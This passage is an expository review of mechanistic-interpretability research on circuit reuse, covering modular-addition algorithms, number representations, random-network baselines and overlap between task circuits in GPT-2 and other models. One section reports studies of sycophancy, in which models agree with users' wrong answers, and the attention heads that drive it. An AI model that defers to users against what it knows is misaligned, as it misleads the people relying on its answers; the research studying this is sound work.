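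The pizza algorithm has a characteristic weakness. On a clock face, 3 and 9 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 4 and 10, although the sums are 0 and 2. The score for each answer includes a factor that reflects this:

pizza score = |cos(πk(a − b) / n)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c) / n)

The first factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle. In a network whose attention Zhong and colleagues held constant, this formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Using several circles compensates for the near-zero factor, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

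Which algorithm a network learned depended largely on a setting that controlled how much of the normal attention mechanism it kept. Low settings favoured the pizza algorithm and high settings the clock, and wider networks needed a higher setting to learn the clock. Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers on circles.

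Chughtai and colleagues' test probably wouldn't separate the two algorithms, because a pizza network also computes the terms for a + b that they looked for, multiplied by the extra factor. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two are versions of one more abstract algorithm. It reexamines a pizza network from the earlier study and finds that the network's neurons form clusters, one for each frequency. A neuron with frequency 15, for example, responds to numbers about four apart (59/15 ≈ 3.9). Each cluster narrows down the answer, and together they identify it, much as the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify an hour on a 12-hour clock. The clusters in a clock network work similarly.

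Whether the clock and the pizza are the same mechanism therefore depends on what a researcher wants to predict. The abstract description applies to both and explains why several frequencies are useful, but it doesn't predict that only the pizza network will perform worse on opposite numbers. A researcher who assumed that the details of a clock network carried over to a pizza network would get this wrong.

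### Why different models represent numbers alike

Language models also have recurring mechanisms for numbers. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that map an item in an ordered series to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". These heads appear in models of different sizes and architectures, and they rely on features that represent numbers by their remainder after division by ten. They also perform unrelated tasks, so finding a successor head in a new model doesn't establish everything it does there.

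Remainders after division by ten might recur simply because people write in base ten. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for repeating patterns in how models represent the numbers 0 to 999. They found strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, in other types of language model and in much older word embeddings, which assign a fixed vector to each word. They also found them without a model, in a count of how often each number appears in the training text, presumably because writers favour round numbers.

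A repeating pattern doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. Fu and colleagues prove this with a construction that, in its simplest form, represents a number by a single value:

value = A × last digit + B × remaining digits

Let A be 1. If B is 0.001, every number ending in 3 has a value close to 3, so the last digit is easy to recover. If B is 1, then 13 has the value 3 + 1 = 4, the same value as the number 4. The period-10 pattern is equally strong in both cases because its strength depends only on A.

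To check this in real models, Fu and colleagues trained several architectures on identical text and tested whether a simple classifier could recover each number's last digit from its vector. A transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored near 0, although its period-10 pattern was stronger than the transformer's. The LSTM learned a usable representation once the researchers added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input, as in a transformer.

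They then replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies. The transformer still learned the repeating patterns, but the classifier's score fell to chance. When they instead kept the sequences of numbers but moved them to unrelated passages, the score fell to 29. The patterns therefore needed only the number frequencies, while the usable representation depended on how numbers relate to their context. The classifier shows only that the information is present, which doesn't establish that the model uses it, but the model trained on normal text did later learn long addition markedly faster than the one trained on random numbers.

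Biologists face a similar problem when species share a trait. Humans and bats inherited the same forelimb bones from a common ancestor, so the two species aren't independent evidence that this arrangement is the best one. Separately trained networks have no common ancestor, but sharing an architecture, data or a task can also keep them from being independent evidence. Fu and colleagues prefer a comparison with *convergent evolution*, such as the separate evolution of eyes in vertebrates and octopuses. Convergence is evidence of function only if the demands of the task caused it. Eyes recur because they are useful, but the patterns in the LSTM recur because of how often people write certain numbers.

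Models trained only on arithmetic show how a task's requirements affect what a network learns. In Fu and colleagues' models, numbers of up to nine digits were split into tokens of up to three digits. To add two such numbers, the model had to add each block of three digits mod 1,000 and carry the rest. Networks with different seeds and training methods all learned usable patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the model didn't have to carry, and the representations differed from seed to seed. In base 15, the periods changed to 3, 5 and 15. The mechanism recurred when the task required it and changed when the task changed, which is much better evidence that it has a function than recurrence in a dozen models trained on similar text.

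### Comparing with untrained networks

Some structure might recur without any training. The simplest check is to apply the same interpretability method to a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for *sparse autoencoders* in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers often rate these features automatically by having a language model describe when each feature is active, then measuring how well the description identifies the active cases.

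In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, features from randomised networks often got ratings similar to those of features from trained networks, especially in the larger models. Ratings dropped to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network preserves enough of its input for a feature to pick out a particular word, and "active on the word 'the'" is an accurate description of such a feature. Two untrained networks could therefore appear to share many interpretable features only because they were given the same text.

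The trained models did differ in that features in their later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random networks remained tied to one or a few. So the baseline doesn't show that the features of trained models are illusory, only that neither a high rating nor the recurrence of highly rated features is evidence that training produced them.

Other methods pass the same check. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in single dimensions of a model's activity. With random weights, none of 175 features reached its threshold in a Qwen or Gemma model, but 11 did in a Mistral model. A separate search without predefined features returned one candidate from the three random networks, and its tokens, such as "widely", "itched" and "installed", had no common meaning. The study used only one set of random weights for each model, but the contrast with the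 trained models was large.

A random network is still an undemanding null model, because it removes everything that training does. It can't distinguish a mechanism that the model uses from a by-product of learning simple statistics. The LSTM's number patterns could pass such a test and still be useless for finding the last digit. Other baselines isolate different explanations:

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
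|---|---|
| Random parts of the same trained model | Any parts of that size would have the same effect |
| The same architecture with random weights | The architecture and input text are enough |
| The same architecture trained on altered text | The regularities left in the text are enough |

Bayat Makou and colleagues used the first kind for their copying circuits, each of which outperformed all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. *Reading Without a Reader* used it for induction heads, with mixed results. Fu and colleagues used random numbers as the third kind, and the usable number representation passed because it disappeared when they removed the relevant regularity.

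## Indirect objects and coloured objects: one circuit for two tasks

In 2023, Merullo and colleagues asked whether two tasks use the same heads within a single model, GPT-2 medium. Their comparison is still the standard evidence for reuse. Earlier evidence concerned simple components such as induction heads, and nobody had shown that a larger part of a circuit could serve a second task.

### Choosing between two names

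The first task was the indirect-object task. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small works in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and add its position to the residual stream. Induction heads supply much the same information by another route.
2. At the final "to", *inhibition heads* attend to the second "John" and bring this information to the last position, where it changes the queries of the heads in the next step.
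3. *Mover heads*, also at the final "to", attend to the names in the prompt and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Inhibition steers them away from "John", so they mostly attend to "Mary".

They traced the circuit backwards from the output with *path patching*. This method replaces one head's output with its output on another prompt, but lets the change directly affect only one chosen part of the model, such as the logits or the mover heads' queries. They also tested the mover heads outside the task, by calculating which tokens each would promote if it attended only to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

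GPT-2 small does poorly on the second task, so Merullo and colleagues first had to find the indirect-object circuit again in GPT-2 medium. They found the same types of head, but the *negative mover heads*, which lower the logit of whatever token they attend to, behaved differently. In GPT-2 small these heads lower the logit of the right answer, but in GPT-2 medium the negative mover attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of the wrong answer. Measured by path patching, it was the most important head for the task.

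### Naming a colour

The prompts for the coloured-objects task begin with a worked example. They then list three new objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask what colour one of them is. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

When the question is about the pencil, duplicate-token and induction heads link the word "pencil" in the question to its earlier appearance in the list. *Content-gatherer heads* then attend to the question from the last position and pass on which object it is about. This directs the mover heads to "blue", which they copy to the output. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to steer the mover heads, towards an item in the coloured-objects task and away from one in the indirect-object task.

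To check the content gatherers, Merullo and colleagues blocked three of these heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about chance among three colours. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

### What the 78% is worth

To compare the circuits, Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. They chose 2% because it was the lowest cut-off that still included the heads they had identified in both circuits. The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 heads, which gives the 78% figure. Of the other seven, four were only in the indirect-object circuit (three inhibition heads and the negative mover) and three were only in the coloured-objects circuit (the content gatherers).

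The cut-off doesn't fully explain this count. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads, and 2% of 384 is about eight. Three stages would then give each task at most 24 heads, which is fewer than the 25 that the tasks supposedly share. Some other choice must have affected the total, and Merullo and colleagues say overlap is hard to quantify.

If we take the published numbers at face value, the circuits have 29 and 28 heads. Two random circuits of those sizes would share

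29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1 heads

The real overlap is about twelve times as large as we would expect if both circuits were drawn uniformly from all the heads. But if only 60 heads were ever useful for copying a word from a prompt, two random circuits of 29 and 28 heads drawn from those 60 would share about 14 (29 × 28 / 60 ≈ 13.5).

Merullo and colleagues argued that the overlap was not trivial by comparing both circuits with one for a *greater-than* task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Of the 18 components in this circuit, three (17%) also belonged to the indirect-object circuit and four (22%) to the coloured-objects circuit. By contrast, the indirect-object and coloured-objects circuits share 25 components, which is 89% of the 28 in the smaller circuit.

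Some of this contrast comes from which components Merullo and colleagues counted. Half of the greater-than components are MLP blocks, which could not have appeared in the other two circuits because there they patched only attention heads. If we count only heads, the greater-than circuit shares three of its nine with one of those circuits and four with the other. A further circuit, for naming capital cities, shares four of its seven heads with both original tasks. The uniform null model predicts less than one shared head in each of these comparisons, so even quite different tasks share far more heads than it predicts. The overlap of 25 heads is still unusually large, but by much less than a factor of twelve.

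*Test, then Route* (2026) gives another reason to expect some overlap. In Gemma-3-4B, three of ten mover heads for the indirect-object task also help the model apply an if–then rule stated in the prompt. The study attributes this overlap to general machinery for producing an answer in the late layers.

A stricter control would draw random heads from the same layers as the heads being tested. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used this control in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They selected eight heads in a Pythia model using prompts made of repeated symbols, then ablated them while the model judged which of two claims had more supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. However, both kinds of prompt called for a yes-or-no answer, so the heads might help produce answers in that format rather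 than weigh evidence.

Merullo and colleagues chose the coloured-objects task because it seemed to need a similar strategy to the indirect-object task, selecting one item from several in the prompt. This makes the result a successful prediction, but the tasks have a lot in common, so the 78% doesn't estimate how much two typical tasks share. A general-purpose set of copying heads would also fit the prediction.

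The exact overlap also didn't carry over to larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on the output in each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. The tasks still had a function in common in XL, because at least four of the heads for the indirect-object task also acted as mover heads in the coloured-objects task, although they weren't among the most important heads there.

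### Repairing the second task

The experiment on the heads that the tasks did not share is more informative. The inhibition heads were active in the coloured-objects task, but they attended to the right colour as well as the wrong ones. Patching in their activity from another prompt improved the model's margin by 1% to 3%, so they were slightly harmful. The negative mover mostly attended to the first word of the prompt, where it had little effect.

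Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if the inhibition and mover heads form a reusable subcircuit, the model should do better once the inhibition heads attend to the right places. In the pencil example, this meant making each inhibition head attend equally to the two wrong answers, "black" and "yellow". They did the same with the negative mover.

| Heads with attention set by hand | Accuracy |
|---|---|
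| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Setting all four heads corrected 441 of the model's 504 errors on 1,000 prompts and introduced no new ones. Separately, setting the inhibition heads gave a net gain of 319 and setting the negative mover gave a net gain of 285, for a total of 604. If the combination corrects every error that either intervention corrects alone, each intervention must be able to correct the same 163 or more errors on its own.

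The negative mover's contribution provides little evidence about a subcircuit. This head lowers the logit of anything it attends to, so making it attend to the two wrong colours leaves the right colour with a higher logit than either. The result shows that the head lowers the logits of colours as well as names, but it would do so even if the inhibition heads didn't exist.

The inhibition heads provide a better test because most of their effect should pass through the mover heads. If the heads work as they do in the indirect-object circuit, the mover heads should then attend less to the wrong colours. Their attention to those colours did fall, by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. The mover heads' direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Across the model's other heads, those with a larger direct effect on the answer beforehand tended to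 gain more (rank correlation 0.69). One inhibition head also lowers the logits of the colours it attends to, but Merullo and colleagues judged this effect too weak to explain the improvement.

This is evidence about a connection between heads, which counting shared heads can't provide. The same signal that steers mover heads away from a name can steer them away from a colour. But Merullo and colleagues measured the fall in attention to wrong colours only on the 496 prompts that the model already answered correctly. The same fall in attention probably corrected many of the model's errors, but they didn't measure it on the prompts it got wrong.

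The accuracy figures also need care because the researchers used the answers to set the attention. Marking two of the three possible colours as wrong reveals the right one. The 93.7% accuracy therefore shows that the path from these heads to the output works for colours when researchers supply the right input, not how well GPT-2 medium can use this subcircuit on its own. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model can't supply that input because the content gatherers haven't finished identifying the object by the time the inhibition heads act.

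In terms of Craver and colleagues' roundworm example, the inhibition heads pass the stimulation test for the coloured-objects task but fail the silencing test, since the model does slightly better without their usual signal. The subcircuit is available for the task, but the unmodified model doesn't use it properly. The overlap is therefore evidence that 25 heads take part in both tasks, while the repair is evidence only that four others could be made to do so.

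### Finding the missing item

In a follow-up study, *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for a task in which the inhibition heads help without intervention. To activate these heads, they gave GPT-2 small a list of objects followed by a second list with one object missing, and the model had to name the missing object. The heads did attend to the repeated objects.

To find out what the signal contains, they split the weights that produce each inhibition head's output into 64 simple parts. One or two parts carried most of the signal to a mover head. In the indirect-object task, increasing one of these parts made the mover head avoid the name in one position, and reducing it made the mover head avoid the name in the other, whichever name was correct. Random heads didn't have this effect. The operation therefore seems to be "avoid the item in this position", which is more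 general than avoiding a repeated name. In ordinary web text, the inhibition heads were active mainly in lists and other places where a writer would avoid repetition.

The researchers raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86% by setting the signal from three inhibition heads, again using the right answer to choose the setting. With about ten objects, however, the signal's settings no longer separated the positions cleanly. This could explain why the unmodified model gets worse as lists grow.

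### When both names are repeated

Wang and colleagues also tested the indirect-object circuit by adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again, so that both names were repeated. GPT-2 small then favoured "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it favoured "John" 0.4% of the time. These results are roughly what we would expect if the model avoids repeated names, but a model that did only that would not consistently favour either name when both are repeated.

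Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated how the model still picks the right name. They measured the margin between the right name and the wrong one for the full model, for the original circuit with everything else ablated, and for new circuits they found for each variant.

| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
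|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperformed the model on both variants, but only because of how researchers test circuits. Its duplicate-token heads receive input only from the second "John", and the test replaces all other inputs with averages. The repeated "Mary" therefore never reaches those heads, which leaves "John" as the only name to inhibit. This ablation singled out the wrong answer for the circuit, much as Merullo and colleagues did by hand in their repair.

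The new circuits contain the same 26 heads as the original. One adds 10 edges to the original's 110 and the other adds 20, to carry information from the extra mentions of Mary. The original edges therefore make up 92% of the edges in the first new circuit and 85% in the second. Nainani and colleagues began by adding edges to the original circuit, which favours a high overlap, but they found no important new heads when they searched further with path patching.

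Even complete overlap did not explain the algorithm. An algorithm that removes repeated names gives no answer when both names are repeated, so the heads must also be doing something else. Nainani and colleagues traced part of the difference to a previous-token head that favours whichever name comes first, and the model did better when that name was the right one.

The circuit can also fail on ordinary sentences. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, replaced all activity outside the circuit with activity from another random prompt and looked for the largest disagreements with the full model. They measured disagreement by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Across a million pairs of prompts, it averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. The worst case was a sentence about Sean giving a basketball to Tiffany, where the full model's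 top prediction was "Tiffany" but the circuit's was "them". The greater-than circuit was more reliable, with an average of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31.

The replacement prompts could mention a different place or object, which made the test harsher than the original one. When the places and objects matched, the average divergence fell, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, since many of the worst sentences mention a kiss or a necklace. But four of their ten worst cases involve a basketball, and in all ten the right answer is a typically female name while the replacement prompt contains only typically male ones. Information about gender may also reach the output by a route outside the circuit.

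These comparisons also depend on granularity. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and compares the edges and the signals they carry. At this level, the indirect-object circuits form distinct clusters by prompt format. The indirect-object circuit may therefore be one circuit when described as a set of heads, but several when described by its edges and signals.

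### Do the roles hold up?

Claims about reuse depend on the roles researchers assign to heads, but a head's attention pattern alone is poor evidence of its role. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for the familiar types of head in three models with about a billion parameters each. In Pythia, ablating the apparent name movers improved performance on the indirect-object task by 7 percentage points, while ablating previous-token heads reduced it by 82 points. In OLMo, ablating the apparent name movers reduced performance by 17 points, while ablating previous-token heads improved it by 6 points.

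Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested the heads' published roles by swapping weights between pairs of heads. If two heads do the same job, a swap should barely change the model's predictions. They scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The published groups for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, and those for the coloured-objects task in GPT-2 medium scored 0.02. Random groups scored about −0.28 for both tasks.

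The coloured-objects roles are therefore better than random, but a typical head in that circuit is about as interchangeable with heads from another group as with those in its own. One mover head can't simply replace another. The roles may still be right, since two mover heads in different layers may need different weights to do the same job.

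## Unrelated tasks: when circuits overlap anyway

The 78% overlap between the indirect-object and coloured-objects circuits is hard to judge without knowing how much the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap. Li and Subramani measured circuit overlap across six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the indirect-object task, finding an object's colour in a passage, and two sets of science questions, one easy and one hard, from the ARC benchmark. The colour task and both ARC tasks are multiple-choice, so the model answers with a letter.

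### Consistency and specificity

For each task, Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples, keeping the top 10% of components. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these example circuits. They then measured *consistency*, the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. They did this with EAP-IG and relevance patching, first for attention heads and MLP blocks and then for MLP neurons.

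To measure specificity, they ablated each task's circuit in turn and tested the model on all six tasks:

specificity gap for task A = accuracy drop on A from ablating A's circuit − average accuracy drop on A from ablating each of the other five circuits

Suppose that ablating the addition circuit lowers the model's accuracy on addition by 60 points, and that ablating another task's circuit lowers it by 58 points on average. The other circuits are then almost as necessary for addition as the addition circuit itself.

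| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median consistency | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Heads and blocks were consistent across examples but barely specific to a task, while neurons were specific but inconsistent. The pattern held when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. Sparse autoencoder features, which they tested in one model, behaved much like neurons. The indirect-object task was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

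Circuit size does not explain the neurons' specificity. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the harder ARC questions has about 173 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits average about 2,600. Ablating the small circuit still removed at least 55% of the model's accuracy on those questions, compared with an average of at most 31% for the others.

### Matching the random control

Removing any large set of components will damage a model. Li and Subramani therefore compared each circuit with a random set from the rest of the model that had the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks. For circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating the random set did, and the difference averaged 56% of the model's original accuracy.

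But an exact match was often impossible. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so none remained for the control. A typical EAP-IG circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 22 of the 26 blocks, leaving about four for the control. The control sets must therefore have had fewer blocks than the circuits, and some of the 56% difference may arise only because removing blocks does more damage than removing heads. The neuron comparison, where the difference was 49%, avoids this problem because the average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains only about 1% of the neurons.

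### Why the method matters more than the task

The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for the circuits the two methods found for the same task. So, at the level of heads and blocks, a circuit's contents depended more on the extraction method than on the task.

The methods select different kinds of component. For the indirect-object task in Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit has about 21 MLP blocks and one head, while the relevance-patching circuit has about 4 blocks and 17 heads. They can share at most five components, so their Jaccard index cannot exceed

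5 / (22 + 21 − 5) ≈ 0.13

EAP-IG tends to select blocks on every task in this model, so its circuits for different tasks look similar. If it selected 22 of the 26 blocks at random each time, two circuits would share on average 22 × 22 / 26 ≈ 18.6 blocks, giving an index of about 0.73. The real indices in the two Gemma models range from 0.62 to 1.00. Much of this overlap therefore comes from selecting almost every block, regardless of what the tasks have in common.

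For neurons, the order reverses. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an index of 0.16, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks barely overlapped. The only exception was the two ARC tasks, with indices of 0.35 to 0.56. This shows that the method can find shared neurons when two tasks are nearly the same.

### Seventeen components in every circuit

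In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits share 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. The circuits' tendency to include many MLP blocks doesn't fully explain this overlap. If the same number of blocks were picked at random for each circuit, about 3 would appear in all six. The smallest circuits have about 16 blocks, so 14 is close to the maximum. If heads were picked the same way, the chance of even one appearing in all six would be roughly 1 in 45,000.

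Li and Subramani looked at where the three heads attend from the end of the prompt:

- Head 10 of layer 4 gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Researchers call such a head an *attention sink*.
- Head 18 of layer 15 gives 74% to the body of the prompt. This includes 34% on the digits in addition, 47% on the true and false values in logic, and 47% on the names in the indirect-object task.
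- Head 21 of layer 9 divides its attention between the start marker and the body. In the multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer labels more than most heads do.

The attention sink looks like general machinery. Head 18 of layer 15 is a better candidate for a reusable operation, such as fetching the items a question is about, but its attention pattern doesn't show what the head does with them. The researchers left the 14 blocks for future work.

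Addition was the only task with heads and blocks that were clearly specific to it. Each pair of circuits was split into shared and exclusive components, and on every task except addition, ablating the shared components did the most damage. Ablating the components exclusive to the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, but only 25% on the other tasks. A circuit can therefore contain task-specific components even when it mostly overlaps with others.

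### Does reuse help a model generalise?

Li and Subramani also offer a more favourable reading of the overlap. They suggest that training may produce reusable operations that support many behaviours, which could be how models handle new situations. A small specificity gap is consistent with this idea, but it is equally consistent with the shared components merely keeping the model running. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't include a task chosen as one that should not need a particular operation.

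The neuron results count against the idea that a shared MLP block performs one operation for every task. If it did, we would expect the tasks to share neurons inside the block. The ARC tasks do, but the others share very few. The neuron analysis leaves out the attention heads, so it doesn't rule out shared operations there.

If reuse supports generalisation, we might expect it to grow as a model improves during training. Li and Subramani measured reuse across public checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small model, as the share of each example's circuit made up of components found in at least 95% of examples. This share was highest, at 44% to 67%, in the first 32 billion tokens of training, when accuracy on most tasks was near chance, and then declined. In a final stage of training on curated data, accuracy on the colour task rose from 38% to 98% and its share rose to about 30%, but the share for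 the indirect-object task fell to 7%.

Reuse therefore didn't simply increase with ability. This is weak evidence against the favourable reading, because it comes from only one model and concerns reuse across examples of one task rather than across tasks.

### Sycophancy and lying

Overlap is more informative when researchers compare it with a stricter null model. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, made this comparison for two related behaviours in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. One was *sycophancy*, agreeing with a user who states a wrong answer and asks "Am I correct?" The other was judging whether a statement is true or false, which Pandey calls factual lying. The two sets of prompts used different facts.

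For each behaviour, Pandey ranked heads by how much their output changed between correct and incorrect claims. Pandey counted the top K = √N (rounded up) of a model's N heads as important, so that two random sets would share about one head. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same across behaviours. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%.

A *hypergeometric test* gives the probability of such an overlap if every head is equally likely to rank in the top K:

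P(k shared) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, K − k) / C(N, K)

C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. For 13 or more shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the probability is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷.

This is again the uniform null model, which ignores the possibility that important heads cluster in certain layers. If the top 15 heads for both behaviours all came from the same three layers of eight heads, two random sets of 15 from those layers would share about 9 (15 × 15 / 24). Pandey therefore also used a *layer-stratified permutation test*, which shuffles heads only within each layer and so keeps the number of important heads per layer fixed. The shuffles did not come close to the real overlap in any of the eight models tested (p < 0.0001, the smallest value that 10,000 shuffles can give).

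Some heads might rank highly on any contrast. Rankings for unrelated contrasts, such as sentiment and topic, overlapped at 4 to 7 times the chance level. In Gemma-2-2B, a question-answering task shared 13 of its top 15 heads with sycophancy when the task involved judging correctness, but only 5 when it didn't. A fairer baseline for this model is therefore about 5 shared heads rather than the 1 expected by chance, and 13 is still clearly above it.

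### What the shared heads do

Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging facts, which went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. The same heads ranked at the top for both tasks, but only one task depended on them, so overlap alone does not show that both tasks need the shared heads. Accuracy in Qwen3-8B stayed at 50%, which is less informative because guessing would score the same.

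Another control used random heads with output weights as large as the shared heads'. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the shared heads moved the model's margin between agreeing and disagreeing by 3.91, compared with 0.61 for the matched random heads. In Mistral-7B, the shifts were much closer, at 0.45 and 0.31.

Results for the largest models depended on the direction of the intervention:

| Model | Gap restored by patching in shared heads | Random heads | Effect of ablating shared heads | Random heads |
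|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1% | 0.7% | −5.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | −3.4% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

Pandey describes the heads in the 70-billion-parameter models as sufficient but not uniquely necessary, and attributes the failed ablations to other heads that can perform the same function. This is plausible, since the shared heads make up only about 1% of the total. But "sufficient" is too strong a word for heads that restore 13% of the gap, and nobody has yet identified the other heads. By contrast, removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 in Llama-3.3-70B.

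Opinions are the clearest case of shared heads without shared content. Pandey compared prompts in which the model agreed or disagreed with claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", which have no correct answer. In Gemma-2-2B, four heads ranked in the top 15 for all three of sycophancy, factual judgement and opinion, about 51 times the 0.08 heads expected by chance.

However, the direction that represented agreement with an opinion was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness. Zeroing the heads common to all three tasks had small effects on opinions, and the effects had opposite signs in different models. The overlap alone would have been strong statistical evidence for a common mechanism, but the interventions don't support one.

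### Copying a distracting word

The evidence for a shared operation is better in the next case. After reading "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model gives "Tokyo" a higher probability than it would without the first sentence. Researchers call this *contextual entrainment*. Earlier work had found heads that contribute to it and described them as largely specific to one relation, such as the one between countries and capitals.

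Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched for these heads in Llama-3.1-8B using 19 relations from four families, including parts of objects and kinds of animal. For each relation, they chose the 80 heads whose ablation best restored the model's preference for the right answer. They then ablated the same heads on other relations and calculated

recovery = improvement in margin from ablation / loss of margin caused by the distracting sentence

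Heads found with one relation had an average recovery of 0.84 on relations from other families and 0.96 on other relations in the same family. Recovery was higher still on the relation used to find them. Random sets of 80 heads, including sets from the same layers, had no effect or made the problem worse. The heads therefore work across relations, but they work better on relations closer to the one used to find them.

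A search that mixed all the relations produced a "global" set of 80 heads. Zheng and Shi report that 75 of these also appeared in at least one search on a single relation. This is less impressive than it sounds. The model has 1,024 heads, and each of the 19 searches selected 80, so the chance that a given head appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 80/1,024)¹⁹ ≈ 0.79

About 63 of the 80 would therefore turn up by chance. The average overlap is much stronger evidence. A search on a single relation shared about 33 heads with the global set, compared with 6.25 expected by chance. A search on a whole family shared about 40.

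The researchers also checked tasks that shouldn't need the copying operation. When the prompt had no distracting sentence, ablating the global set didn't impair the model's ability to complete facts. The right answer was among its top three choices 84% of the time, compared with 83% before. Ablating the heads found with a single relation reduced this to 78.5% on average. Searching across varied relations seems to have filtered out heads that help with a particular kind of fact.

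This comes close to the pattern expected of a unit with a specific operation, since ablation affects copying across many relations but spares ordinary recall. However, the global set's average recovery was 1.46, so ablating it did more than undo the distraction. On harder tasks that require the model to use examples in the prompt, ablation also reduced how often the right answer was among the model's top ten choices, from 67% to 61%. Some of the heads probably also do useful copying.

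### Language and arithmetic

If circuits reflect what a task requires, their overlap should depend on the operation rather than the wording. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested this with ten tasks in five models. The circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" differed from the one for spelling out the same expression in words, whereas sums written in digits and in words had similar circuits. Arithmetic circuits also differed from those for grammar tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

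Besides comparing edges, Kisako and colleagues tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. While running task A, they kept the normal activity on the edges of task B's circuit and patched every other edge with activity from a prompt with a different answer. Circuits for arithmetic generally did poorly on grammar, and vice versa. Circuits failed to transfer even between two tasks about structure, identifying which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first and finding the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence.

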